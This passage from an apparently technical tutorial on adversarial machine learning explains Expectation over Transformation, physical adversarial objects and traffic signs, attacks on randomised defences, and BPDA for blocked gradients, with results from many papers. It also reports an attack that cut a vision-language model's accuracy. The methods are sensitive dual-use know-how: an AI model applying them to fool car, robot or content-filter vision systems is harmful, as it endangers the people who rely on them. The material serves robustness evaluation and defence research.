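Suppose brightness varies uniformly between 0.8 and 1.2, and the fixed set contains the factors 0.8, 0.95 and 1.05. The attacker looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier label the toy cat a dog under all three. Moving each pixel by slightly more than 0.1075 is enough. On new draws, the attack fails whenever the factor exceeds about 1.05, which happens roughly 37% of the time.

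The best average loss an attack can reach on a random fixed set of transformations is, in expectation, at least as high as the best it can reach on the whole distribution, because x′ can be fitted to the particular transformations in the set. This overfitting is therefore likely to inflate a success rate measured on the transformations used for optimisation, so testing requires held-out transformations that the attack has never used.

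DARTS, an early method for printing adversarial traffic signs, fixed its set of transformations before the optimisation began. Its designers found that a larger set generally made the signs more robust but slowed each step. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues kept most of the method but drew a new batch of transformations at each step. Over 3,000 steps, a batch of 32 covers 96,000 different transformations. Batches of 32 and 256 gave similar results, so they used 32 to save computation. They don't report a direct comparison of success rates between fixed and fresh sets.

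### Photographs, models and printed objects

Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on flat images, computer models of objects, and two objects they had 3D-printed. They attacked Inception-v3, which classifies 78% of ImageNet test photographs correctly, and chose every target class at random.

They did not enforce the distance constraint by projection, which would be complicated when the distance is itself an average over transformed images. Instead they subtracted a penalty:

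maximise E[ log P(target class | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

LAB is a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. Both terms use the same sampled transformations, and the constant λ sets the trade-off between them, much as c does in Carlini and Wagner's attack. The penalty weighted by λ discourages visible changes but does not impose a strict perturbation budget like those in PGD evaluations, so the results cannot be read as robust accuracy at a given ε.

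For flat images, the transformations combined rescaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotation by up to 22.5° in either direction, a small shift in brightness, Gaussian noise, and placement anywhere within the frame. Athalye and colleagues attacked 1,000 photographs and tested each altered photograph under 1,000 new random transformations. The network chose the target class under 96.4% of those transformations on average.

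Three-dimensional objects need a renderer, the program that computes what a camera would see. The attacker controls the texture x, the colour pattern on the object's surface, and must differentiate the rendered picture with respect to it. Once the pose, lighting and camera are fixed, each pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. The whole picture is therefore

t(x) = Mx + b

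where M records which texture pixels contribute to which picture pixels, and b supplies the background. The derivative is just M, so the backward pass multiplies by Mᵀ. Athalye and colleagues modified an existing renderer to report the texture coordinates behind every pixel on the screen, built M and b from them, and never had to differentiate the renderer itself.

Changing an object's colours never moves its outline, because M depends on the pose and not on the texture. The jump in brightness at the outline therefore does not bring back the threshold problem. Changing the object's shape would move edges across pixels, and the sampled gradients would miss that effect.

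Each new pose requires a new M and b, which are slow to compute. The attack therefore used batches of 40 poses and reused up to 80% of them in the next step, so at least eight were new. The estimate is then no longer strictly unbiased, because the current texture has already adapted to the reused poses. Adding new poses at each step limits this bias, and the final tests used separate random poses.

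There were ten models, including a barrel, a dog, a sofa and a taxi, and 20 target classes for each. Mean targeted success over the 200 resulting objects was 83.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points and a long tail of objects far below the mean.

For the printed objects, the attack also had to allow for camera noise, stronger changes in lighting, and the printer's poor colour accuracy. Athalye and colleagues let each colour channel vary independently by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3, plus a shift of up to 0.15. They printed a turtle that they meant the network to classify as a rifle and a baseball that they meant it to classify as an espresso, then photographed each object 100 times while walking around it.

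| Test of Athalye and colleagues | Items | Views per item | Target class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat images, simulated | 1,000 | 1,000 | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 3D models, simulated | 200 | 100 | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle | 1 | 100 | 82% | 2% |
| Printed baseball | 1 | 100 | 59% | 10% |

The network classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly in every photograph, so the change in label comes from the texture and not from the printing or the camera. In the simulations, however, it correctly classified only 70.0% of the unaltered flat images and 68.8% of the unaltered models once they were transformed. The fall to 1% under attack is still large, but it starts from about 70% rather than 100%.

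When the attack missed its target label, the network often chose a related one. "Revolver" was the turtle's second most common label, and the network sometimes classified the baseball as coffee or a bakery. The printed results prove that such objects exist, which people had doubted. Two objects are too few to establish how often the method works, and the gap between 82% and 59% suggests that its success rate varies a good deal.

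### What a wider distribution costs

A perturbation that has to work under more transformations generally has to be larger. On the toy cat, an L∞ change just above 0.1 is enough if the brightness never varies. The change must exceed 0.126 to work for every brightness factor up to 1.2, and 0.152 for every factor up to 1.5.

Athalye and colleagues also found that an image that had to withstand only rotation needed less perturbation than one that had to withstand rotation, translation and rescaling. Their 3D textures differed from the originals by about a hundred times as much per pixel, in LAB distance, as their 2D images did, though this comparison is rough because the objects and penalties also differed. In the extreme case where a transformation replaces every pixel with a random value, no perturbation can work, because the classifier's input no longer depends on the attacker's image.

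Brown and colleagues' adversarial patch had to work across many images and positions, and it needed a much larger area than attacks on one image at one position, some of which succeed by changing a single pixel. Even at that size the patch tolerates limited rotation, and their paper advises keeping the printable version within 20° of upright.

Recent papers still choose their ranges largely by judgement. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) designs patches for the edges of traffic signs. *Vision Transformers* (2025) attacks networks that process an image as a sequence of small tiles. Both apply random transformations during optimisation, but over quite different ranges:

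| | Athalye and colleagues, flat images | *The Outline of Deception* | *Vision Transformers* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | ±22.5° | ±15° | ±20° |
| Scale | 0.9 to 1.4 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.25 to 1.25 |
| Brightness | shift of ±0.05 | factor of 0.8 to 1.2 | shift of ±0.1 |
| Contrast | not varied | factor of 0.9 to 1.1 | factor of 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Perspective | not varied | not varied | approximated by shear |

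*The Outline of Deception* uses a scale range of 0.9 to 1.1, which is narrow for a sign that a driver approaches. A sign seen from 40 metres looks four times as large from 10. The range may be enough if the system crops each sign and resizes it before classification. Otherwise, the optimisation doesn't cover most of the approach.

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured how the range of transformations used to optimise a patch affects how well it works once in place. They rebuilt real scenes as 3D models from photographs, attached a fixed patch to an object in each, and rendered the result from many viewpoints. Patches optimised without EOT worked almost only near the view they were made for. Weak transformations helped only slightly. Strong ones widened the range of distances and angles at which the patch worked, but very strong ones brought no consistent further gain.

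The kind of transformation mattered at least as much as its strength. Patches optimised only against geometric changes, such as rotation, scaling and perspective, gained nearly the full benefit of the complete mixture across viewing angles, though the mixture did better when the distance changed. Patches optimised only against blur, noise and compression, or only against loss of camera resolution, had success rates close to zero from most viewpoints. Penalties for unprintable colours, rough texture and large pixel changes made little difference to where a patch worked. An attacker with limited computing time should therefore prioritise geometric transformations.

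Averaging over positions also measures how well a patch works when placed at random, although an attacker can often choose where to put it. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, pasted ready-made patches at a dense grid of positions on ImageNet photographs. One patch, covering 5% of the picture, fooled a standard ResNet-50 network on 39% of images when placed at random, but on 84% of images it worked in at least one position. When the same patch was shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels, 0.2% of the picture, it still worked in at least one position on 69% of images.

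An attacker can benefit from choosing where to put the patch without searching every position. Kimhi and colleagues used a separate network to find the main object and put the larger patch there, which raised the success rate from 39% to 46% without access to the classifier. An average over random positions is the right measure for a sticker that could end up anywhere, but it understates the threat from an attacker who chooses the position.

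### When the distribution does not match the world

EOT gives no guarantee for transformations outside the chosen distribution, and the real distribution of photographs is unknown. Athalye and colleagues therefore chose wide ranges of transformations. They found this crude approximation good enough for their turtle, which fooled the network under very different lighting.

The alternative is to model the real process more closely. *TRAP* (2026) attacks models that control robots from camera images. It trains a small network to predict how printing and photographing will alter each colour, then optimises the patch through that network. A learned colour map allows a smaller perturbation than sampling from a wide range of random colour errors, provided the printer behaves as it did when the map was made. Athalye and colleagues preferred the random range because they saw colours vary from one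 print to the next.

*TRAP* models geometry with a homography, a 3 × 3 matrix that describes exactly how a flat surface appears to an ideal camera from any position. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Based Cargo Occupancy Estimation via Differentiable 3D Simulation* (2025) optimises patches inside an end-to-end differentiable renderer that also models lighting and surfaces. It reports that these patches outperformed patches optimised on flat images in a comparison over 5,910 scenes. Those scenes were also rendered, so the advantage may be smaller in a real trailer.

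Yuan and Zhang checked simulation against photographs. They fixed printed patches to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 pictures of each. For every picture, they made a matching simulation by warping the flat patch to fit the camera's position and pasting it into the scene. Overall, the pasted patches succeeded 51.7% of the time and the printed ones 45.3%, which looks like fair agreement.

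The agreement disappears when the results are broken down by viewpoint. At less than a metre and more than 45° off centre, pasting predicted 59.9% success, but the printed patches succeeded in only 0.19% of views. Beyond three metres, pasting underestimated success for nearly head-on views, predicting 13.9% when the printed patches reached 24.7%. Yuan and Zhang attribute the first failure to pasted patches keeping too much of their frontal appearance at steep angles. That can't fully explain it, because at one to three metres the printed patches succeeded in 66.9% of views at equally steep angles. Their 3D method predicted success in the close, steep views almost perfectly, but overestimated it beyond three metres by 15 to 17 percentage points.

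These figures concern testing, but the same weakness affects optimisation. An attack that averages over pasted patches optimises partly for views that no camera will record in that form, and it receives no gradient from effects the simulation leaves out. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) finds a marked gap between simulated and physical attacks on robots, and attributes it to clutter, noise, motion blur and stronger perspective in the real footage. Some of that gap comes from the robot's control rather than the images, since motion smoothing can compensate for a few bad decisions.

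Morgulis and colleagues narrowed the gap by adding a physical test before printing. They displayed about 1,500 adversarial speed-limit signs on a television, photographed them from distances of 7 to 15 metres and at various angles, and ran the photographs through a classifier not used in the optimisation. About 100 signs fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it read the original sign correctly. They picked some of these by hand, printed them at full size, and drove a production car past them on a test track.

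Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car's sign-recognition system, and they did so on almost every lap. This is impressive because the attackers had no access to the system's weights or design. However, the printed signs had already passed a severe selection, so 40% is not the chance that a newly optimised sign will work. The figure also includes signs that made the system freeze for about a minute, which Morgulis and colleagues counted as successes although no one had optimised for that.

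## Attacking classifiers that randomise their input or their layers

Some defences make the classifier random. They resize the image or add noise to it before classification, or switch off randomly chosen units inside the network, drawing new random values for every prediction. An attacker who knows the distribution of these values but not the values drawn can use EOT here too, with the defence's randomness in place of camera angles and lighting. However, the defender chooses this randomness, and may choose it to make the gradient hard to estimate.

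### How noise weakens the attack

Let g be the input gradient for one random draw, μ its mean over all draws, and V the average squared distance between the two. Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, give the error of an average ĝ over n independent draws:

E‖ĝ − μ‖² = V / n

If a pixel's gradient has standard deviation σ across random draws, its average over n independent draws has standard error σ/√n, so halving that error takes four times as many draws.

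PGD uses only the sign of the average gradient at each pixel. Suppose the gradient at some pixel has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the average over n draws is roughly normal, it has the correct sign with probability Φ(0.2√n), which is about 58% for one draw, 74% for 10 and 98% for 100. If the mean were ten times smaller, the same reliability would take a hundred times as many draws.

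A sign step of size α that has the right sign with probability p moves the pixel (2p − 1)α in the useful direction on average. That is 0.16α with one draw, 0.47α with 10 and 0.95α with 100. If the attacker can compute only 100 gradients in all, 100 steps with one draw each move the pixel a total of about 16α in the useful direction, compared with 4.7α for ten steps with ten draws each and 0.95α for one step with 100 draws. The single-draw steps also scatter the pixel by about 10α, but its overall movement is still in the useful direction roughly 95% of the time. Taking many small steps therefore averages out much of the noise, as long as the gradient changes little along the way and the noise is roughly symmetric.

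Averaging has a limit, however. It improves the estimate of μ but gives no information about the draw that the classifier will make when it sees the finished image. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, work this out for classifiers whose scores are linear in the image. A perturbation δ that points towards the boundary changes the label only if its length reaches

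margin / (‖gradient of the margin‖ · cos α)

Here the margin and its gradient are computed for the random draw used at test time, and α is the angle between δ and the direction that lowers this margin fastest. If every pixel behaved like the one above and had independent noise, α would be about 88° for an attack based on one draw, 84° for 10 draws and 80° for 100. It would still be 79° with unlimited draws, and an attacker who knew the test-time draw could flip the label with a change about a fifth as long as the unlimited-draw attack needs.

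Evaluators should distinguish this remaining angle from the computing time that sampling takes. Sampling only slows the attack, and Athalye and colleagues argue that making attacks ten times slower doesn't make a defence more robust. The angle does hinder any single perturbation. But it is measured relative to an attacker who knows the draw, so it doesn't show that the noisy classifier is more robust than the same classifier without noise.

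### Averaging losses or averaging outputs

Standard EOT computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses. An attacker can also average the classifier's outputs first and compute a single loss from the result. Suppose two draws give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Then

mean of the losses = (−log 0.9 − log 0.1) / 2 = 1.20

loss of the mean = −log((0.9 + 0.1) / 2) = 0.69

The mean of the losses is never the smaller of the two, because −log is a convex function.

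The choice also affects the direction of the step. With two classes, the mean of the losses weights the margin gradients of these draws by 0.05 and 0.45. The larger weight goes to the draw that the classifier already gets wrong, where the attack has little left to gain. A targeted attack tends to do the opposite. The loss of the mean weights both draws by 0.09. Many random defences average their probabilities before choosing a label, so the loss of the mean is the more natural objective for attacking them.

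Unlike the mean of the losses, which is unbiased for any number of draws, the loss of the mean is biased, because the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is not an unbiased estimate of the logarithm. If probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 are equally likely, the expected value of the loss of the mean is 1.20 with one draw, 0.95 with two and 0.73 with ten, while the true value is 0.69.

A third option is to average the logits and use a linear loss, the largest wrong logit minus the correct one. Every draw then has the same weight, however confident the classifier is. This also removes the bias, because the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average. Däubener and Fischer note that this holds only for a fixed wrong class. If different wrong classes have the largest logit in different batches, a little bias returns. This option also fits the defence's decision rule less well, since one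 draw with extreme logits can dominate the mean logits but has limited influence on the mean probability. It has still worked very well in practice, as the experiments below show.

### Two early defences

Athalye and colleagues applied EOT to two randomised defences in their 2018 study. The first, by Xie and colleagues, resizes each 299 × 299 image to a random size between 299 and 330 and places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame of zeros, which gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. Xie and colleagues had attacked their defence using a small fixed set of these combinations, which reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to 32.8% on the images it had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack over many more combinations as computationally impossible.

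The fixed-set attack had overfitted to its set. Athalye and colleagues sampled new combinations at every step and reduced the accuracy to 0.0%, with a budget of 0.031. All their targeted attacks succeeded, even when success required the classifier to be wrong ten times out of ten. An attack does not need to sample every combination, because the gradients for different sizes and positions have a lot in common.

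The other defence, stochastic activation pruning, randomly sets some of the values in each layer to zero, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scales up the rest. Its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged over 10 random draws per step and reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. They also had to fix the backward pass, which divided by numbers very close to zero and made the gradients explode, so the drop in accuracy cannot be credited to sampling alone.

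### A defence with far more randomness

Later defences used more randomness. BaRT, the Barrage of Random Transforms, applies a random selection of image transformations in random order. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) built the strongest defence of this type that they could. They drew on 33 transformations, including noise, blurring, colour changes and distortions of shape, and replaced the non-differentiable operations with smooth ones so that they could compute exact gradients. An automatic search then tuned the frequency or strength of each transformation to maximise accuracy under attack. The classifier averages its probabilities over 20 random draws.

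They tested it on 1,000 images from each of two data sets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Accuracy on Imagenette, budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| Standard EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| New attack of Sitawarin and colleagues | 29.9% | 6.3% |

An evaluation that relied on standard EOT would have overstated robust accuracy on Imagenette by more than 64 percentage points. An adversarially trained network with no randomness had robust accuracy of 37.1% on Imagenette and 45.3% on CIFAR-10, so the tuned defence was worse than this older method on both datasets.

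The new attack changes the loss, the backward pass and the optimiser. It applies a linear loss to the averaged logits. With 800 steps of 10 draws each, standard EOT reduced accuracy on Imagenette to 71.7%, while the linear loss reduced it to 58.3%.

The change to the backward pass reduces the gradient that flows through the network's blocks relative to the gradient that flows around them. The Imagenette classifier is a residual network, in which each block adds its output to its input through a skip connection, so the gradient travels back by both routes. The attack multiplies the part that passes through each block by 0.5. This makes the gradient wrong on purpose, but an earlier study of attacks that transfer between networks had found that the skip connections carry information that different networks share. This matters because a random classifier resembles a very large collection of networks,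 and a perturbation computed on some draws has to transfer to the others. The reweighting lowered accuracy from 58.3% to 51.7%. Three other tricks from the literature on transfer were less reliable and often weakened the attack.

Momentum had the largest effect. Instead of stepping along the current gradient, the attack keeps a running sum:

v ← βv + sign(ĝ)

and steps along v. Old gradients fade by a factor β at each step. With β = 0.9, the sum is about as noisy as a plain average over 19 steps, so 10 draws per step amount to roughly 190, provided the underlying gradient changes slowly. The best β differs between defences. Sitawarin and colleagues avoided tuning it by using aggregated momentum, which keeps several sums with different values of β and averages their steps. Six sums worked well, and any number from four up gave much the same result. Aggregated momentum with the standard EOT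 loss reached 23%, though slowly. The linear loss and the reweighted backward pass without momentum reached 51%. Together they reached 6.3%, and even this attack needed more than a thousand steps before the accuracy levelled off.

More draws per step are no substitute for a better loss. With 200 steps on Imagenette, accuracy was as follows:

| Loss | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
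| Mean of the losses (standard EOT) | 74.8% | 74.5% | 76.1% |
| Cross-entropy of the mean probability | 73.8% | 70.7% | 68.5% |
| Linear loss of the mean logits | 70.7% | 66.6% | 62.5% |
| The same, with reweighted skip connections | 66.9% | 62.6% | 59.6% |

The other rows show that accuracy under standard EOT levels off from 5 draws to 20 for some reason other than an adequate gradient estimate. Someone who ran only standard EOT might conclude that the estimate was adequate.

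Sitawarin and colleagues attribute these results to variance, since the stronger attacks also had gradients that were more consistent from draw to draw. They measure the variance of the gradient's signs, where 1 means pure noise. Standard EOT had a variance of 0.97, which corresponds to a sign that is right about 59% of the time, much like the pixel in the earlier example.

One of their results fits this explanation poorly. BaRT normally reorders its transformations on each draw. When the attack used the same order for all 10 draws within a step, accuracy under EOT dropped from 70.8% to 51.4%. Sharing an order does make the gradients from those draws more similar. But if the order changes from step to step, their average is generally further from the true gradient, because a batch no longer averages out the effect of the order, so something else must explain the stronger attack. Every attack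 except the standard one used a shared order, so the comparison above probably overstates how much the linear loss contributed on its own.

AutoAttack did badly for a simpler reason. Its component attacks usually stop working on an image as soon as the classifier gets it wrong once. This saves time against a deterministic classifier, but a random classifier may have made the error by chance. Suppose a slightly altered image has a 5% chance of being misclassified on each draw. Within 100 independent draws, the attack has a 99.4% chance of seeing an error and stopping, but the image it returns still fools the classifier only 5% of the time. AutoAttack's special mode for random classifiers, which uses 20 draws per step, did even worse and left accuracy at 88.6%, almost the same as with no attack.

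### When EOT is unnecessary

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, question whether EOT was needed to attack most random defences. They repeated earlier attacks with one draw per step and, in most cases, smaller steps. Against random resizing and padding, 200 steps of one draw achieved 100% success, as had the 1,000 steps of 30 draws used by Athalye and colleagues. They broke activation pruning with 500 single-draw steps, while the original attack had used 5,000 gradients. Against a defence that rotated each image by a random angle of up to 90° in either direction, 50 steps of one draw did exactly as well as 10 steps of five.

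The arithmetic of small sign steps predicts this result for modest noise. It means that the defences' designers had mostly tested them with too few attack steps or with steps that were too large, and that randomness protected the classifiers less than it seemed to.

Averaging gradients within each step helps when there is more noise. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to ImageNet pictures, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and ran targeted attacks with 1,000 gradients per image. Attacks using 100 steps of 10 draws succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps of one draw. At a standard deviation of 0.25, plain PGD did well if it ran for more steps. Sitawarin and colleagues' defence, with its 33 transformations, is clearly one of the noisier ones, so the two papers conflict less than they first appear to.

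Gao and colleagues raise a deeper objection to random preprocessing. They argue that training a classifier to tolerate the distortion also weakens the defence. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs makes more mistakes on distorted images, so defenders usually retrain it on them. As the classifier learns to ignore the distortion, it behaves more as if the defence were absent, even under attack.

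They show this with a one-dimensional example. The input x is normal with standard deviation 1 and mean +1 or −1, depending on the class, and the classifier reports the sign of x. The defence adds noise with mean 1 and standard deviation s. Retraining moves the decision threshold to compensate for the shift, and a majority vote over many draws then removes the remaining noise. With s = 1 and an attacker who can move x by 0.5, their formulas give these values:

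| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random defence | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random defence, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Random defence, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as the quantity in the last column, and by that measure the random defence helps until the vote cancels the benefit. Robust accuracy is more commonly measured as a share of all inputs, and by that measure the defence never helps. The defended classifier is right less often even before an attack, and its errors fall disproportionately on inputs that an attacker could have flipped anyway.

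Their experiments on Imagenette support the same conclusion. With up to six BaRT transformations, retraining raised accuracy on unaltered images above 90%, and the success rate of attacks rose to nearly 100%. These results are good evidence about defences that a classifier can learn to ignore, but weaker evidence about those that train the random part itself to resist attack, as several recent proposals do.

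### How many draws are enough

The defence in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) sends each image along a random path through the network. The paper used 10 draws per gradient because more draws gave no significant gain. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), going from one draw to five made transfer attacks much stronger, while going from five to ten added little and took far longer. Both choices were reasonable for the systems tested, but neither number carries over to other defences.

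Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, provide a clear counterexample. Their defence passes each image through one of four small filters, chosen at random, and trains the filters so that their gradients point in different directions. The adaptive attacks in their main results used 5 draws per step. For a vision transformer on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, a separate test with more draws gave:

| Draws per step | Accuracy under attack | Chance that a step misses at least one filter |
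|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.6% | 77% |
| 10 | 44.4% | 22% |
| 20 | 38.6% | 1% |

The last column is calculated by counting and assumes that all four filters are equally likely. It may explain why 5 draws were too few, since most steps missed at least one filter. With only four filters, an attacker doesn't need to sample, because four backward passes, one per filter, give the exact gradient of the expected loss with less computation than 5 random draws. Accuracy was still falling at 20 draws, so the true accuracy under attack may well be below 38.6%.

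Ye and colleagues follow a similar idea in *DIGN*. They freeze an adversarially trained network, insert small trainable functions before its activations, and train these functions under Gaussian noise. They then add 50 passes of a smoothing filter. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack's random mode was 76.1%, compared with 47.0% for the original network. Noise alone lowered accuracy to 39.0%, so any real gain must come from the training and the filter.

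Ye and colleagues observe that gradients from different noise draws are nearly perpendicular. Averaging them can still help the attacker. In the example at the start of this section, two single-draw gradients are also about 88° apart, yet an average over 100 draws gets 98% of the signs right. In an image with thousands of pixels, gradients can share a useful direction and still be almost perpendicular when compared in pairs. Without the filter, the accuracy of *DIGN* fell as the number of draws rose, but with the filter it held up better over the range they tried.

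The 76.1% may be too high, because AutoAttack's random mode left Sitawarin and colleagues' defence at 88.6% before a better attack took it to 6.3%. Ye and colleagues also ran 100 steps with a margin loss, which left 78.3%, but attacking the tuned defence on Imagenette had taken momentum and more than a thousand steps. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) also reports 76.1%, for another random defence on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD with 5 draws each, and warns that stronger adaptive attacks may lower its figures.

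Another check, recommended by Carlini and colleagues, is to fix a single random draw and confirm that the attack succeeds against it. If it fails, the attack has a fault that more sampling won't fix. Once it works, the evaluator can restore the randomness gradually and watch the success rate fall. Adversarial images made on the fixed version can also work well against the random one. *QShield* (2026) studies networks that combine ordinary layers with simulated quantum circuits and some random choices. On handwritten digits, EOT against the random networks reduced accuracy to 8.1–12.2%, while adversarial images made on deterministic variants and transferred to the random networks reduced it to 5.9–10.7%.

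### What counts as fooling a random classifier

A random classifier may label the same image correctly on one draw and wrongly on the next. Let q be the probability of an error on a single draw. Whether an image counts as adversarial then depends on the rule:

| Error rate per draw, q | At least one error in ten draws | Ten errors in ten draws | Majority wrong over many draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | almost 0% | no |
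| 30% | 97% | almost 0% | no |
| 60% | almost 100% | 0.6% | yes |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% | yes |

The right rule depends on how people will use the classifier. If it answers from a single draw, the natural measure is q averaged over images. Ye and colleagues estimate this from 16 new draws for each finished adversarial image. If the classifier takes a vote or averages its outputs, the evaluator should do the same. Gao and colleagues judge each image by a majority of 500 predictions. Sitawarin and colleagues average 20 draws for each prediction, repeat the test ten times, and report the mean accuracy.

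Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, argue for judging every random defence by its expected output, because an error caused by an unlucky draw is not an adversarial example. Their own defence runs a long random process meant to remove perturbations. They found many images whose label varied between runs when they averaged about 10 draws, but was consistently correct with about 150. They therefore count an attack as successful only if it changes the label based on 150 draws. This is fair to a defence that averages 150 draws when in use, but it overstates the robustness of one that uses a single draw, because it ignores errors that occur on a minority of draws. Averaging many draws can add little computation. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, add noise only near the end of the network, and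 100 draws increase the computation by about 2%.

The harshest rule for the defender counts an image as broken after one error in several tries. This counts ordinary mistakes as well as successful attacks. If the classifier gets an unaltered image wrong on q = 2% of draws, that image has an 18% chance of failing at least once in ten draws. Under this rule, Sitawarin and colleagues' defence had 77.3% accuracy on Imagenette against AutoAttack, compared with 85.5% when they averaged over new draws.

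The rule is realistic, though, when an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and needs to succeed only once, as with a filter on uploaded pictures. If the classifier mislabels an image 30% of the time, the image has a 97% chance of getting through within ten attempts. A deterministic classifier that labels the image correctly once would label it correctly every time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) finds that randomness can make a defence more vulnerable to such an attacker and is often unnecessary for robustness. It advises designers to avoid randomness where possible.

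## Preprocessing without a usable gradient

Any preprocessing step, from decoding the file to denoising the image, can block the whole input gradient. Anyone running PGD should therefore first check which steps pass back a gradient.

### Auditing the pipeline

A preprocessing step can block the gradient because of the function it computes, as rounding does, or only because of how it is implemented. Resizing has a usable derivative, but image libraries often resize images outside the software that records operations for backpropagation. The classifier then receives the resized image as a new input, and the backward pass stops there.

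| Step | What it does | What blocks the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a file | Turns bytes into pixel values | The bytes, by nature, so the attack starts after this step |
| Resizing, cropping, normalising | Averages, selects and rescales pixels | Only the code |
| Rounding to 8 bits | Moves each value to one of 256 levels | The rounding, by nature |
| JPEG compression | Rounds the strengths of wave patterns in small blocks | The rounding, by nature; elsewhere only the code |
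| Bit-depth reduction | Rounds each value to one of a few levels | The rounding, by nature |
| Dithering | Rounds to a few levels and passes the error on to neighbouring pixels | The rounding, by nature |
| Denoising with a blur | Averages neighbouring pixels | Only the code |
| Denoising by quilting | Replaces patches with similar ones from clean pictures | The choice of patch, by nature |

Image decoding needs no workaround for its missing gradient, because the attacker can change the pixels directly and save them in a lossless format. The decoder then returns the same pixels, apart from rounding to 8 bits.

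For the other steps, we can tell the two causes apart by changing one pixel by several amounts and watching the step's output. The output of a resize changes in proportion to the pixel, while the output of rounding stays constant and then jumps. If the toy system now rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.25, lowering c from 0.2 to 0.13 has no effect, but lowering it to 0.12 changes its rounded value from 0.25 to 0.

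Rounding is the only step in JPEG compression whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. The encoder splits the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, writes each block as a sum of wave patterns, divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a table, and rounds the result. For example, a strength of 37 with a table entry of 16 gives 2.31, which rounds to 2, and the decoder multiplies this back to 32. The other steps are essentially linear. If the attacker ignores the rounding in the backward pass and differentiates the rest exactly, each decoding step undoes the matching encoding step, so the derivative of the whole is close to the identity. The main exception is that many JPEG files average the colours of neighbouring pixels. An attacker who skips JPEG in the backward pass therefore loses little compared with one who carefully rewrites it in differentiable form.

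### Five remedies

The attacker can deal with a blocked step in several ways, which I list in order of preference:

1. Rewrite the step in differentiable code that computes the same function.
2. During the search, replace it with a smooth function that has almost the same output.
3. Run the real step in the forward pass and use the derivative of a hand-made stand-in in the backward pass. This is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
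4. Do the same with the identity function as the stand-in.
5. Do the same with a neural network trained to imitate the step.

The remedies are ordered by how much of the true derivative they keep, not by how much work they take. The identity approximation needs one line of code, so it is often the first to try.

The finished image has to fool the original pipeline, whichever workaround the attack uses. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) searches for attacks by rewriting the defended network, either with BPDA or by removing a layer. An image that fools the rewritten network may not fool the original, so the search has to favour images that fool both.

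Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) needed only the first remedy in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, where they attacked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Its image processor contains operations that stop the gradient before it reaches the pixels. They rewrote the resizing, the normalisation and the regrouping of pixels into patches in differentiable code, used this version to optimise the perturbation, and evaluated the result with the original processor. If the two versions differ slightly, for example in how they interpolate between pixels, any failure this causes counts against the attack.

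With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the attack raised the logit of a wrong answer and cut accuracy on 100 V* benchmark questions from 42% to 8.7%. On another benchmark, an attack that only queried a related model left accuracy at 49.3% after 300 queries, while the attack using the repaired gradient reduced it to 3.3%.

### Borrowing a derivative

When a step is flat by nature, an exact rewrite only reproduces the zeros. Athalye and colleagues introduced BPDA for this case. Let g be the preprocessing step and u = g(x) the picture that the classifier receives. The chain rule gives

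∇ₓ L(g(x)) = J_gᵀ ∇ᵤ L(u)

where J_g is the table of derivatives of g. BPDA replaces J_g with J_s, the table for a differentiable stand-in s that behaves roughly like g. One step of the attack goes like this:

1. Run the current image x through the real preprocessing to get u, and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate through the classifier to get the gradient at u.
3. Multiply by the stand-in's derivatives at x, where backpropagation would have used those of g.
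4. Take the usual PGD step along the result, then check the label with the real pipeline.

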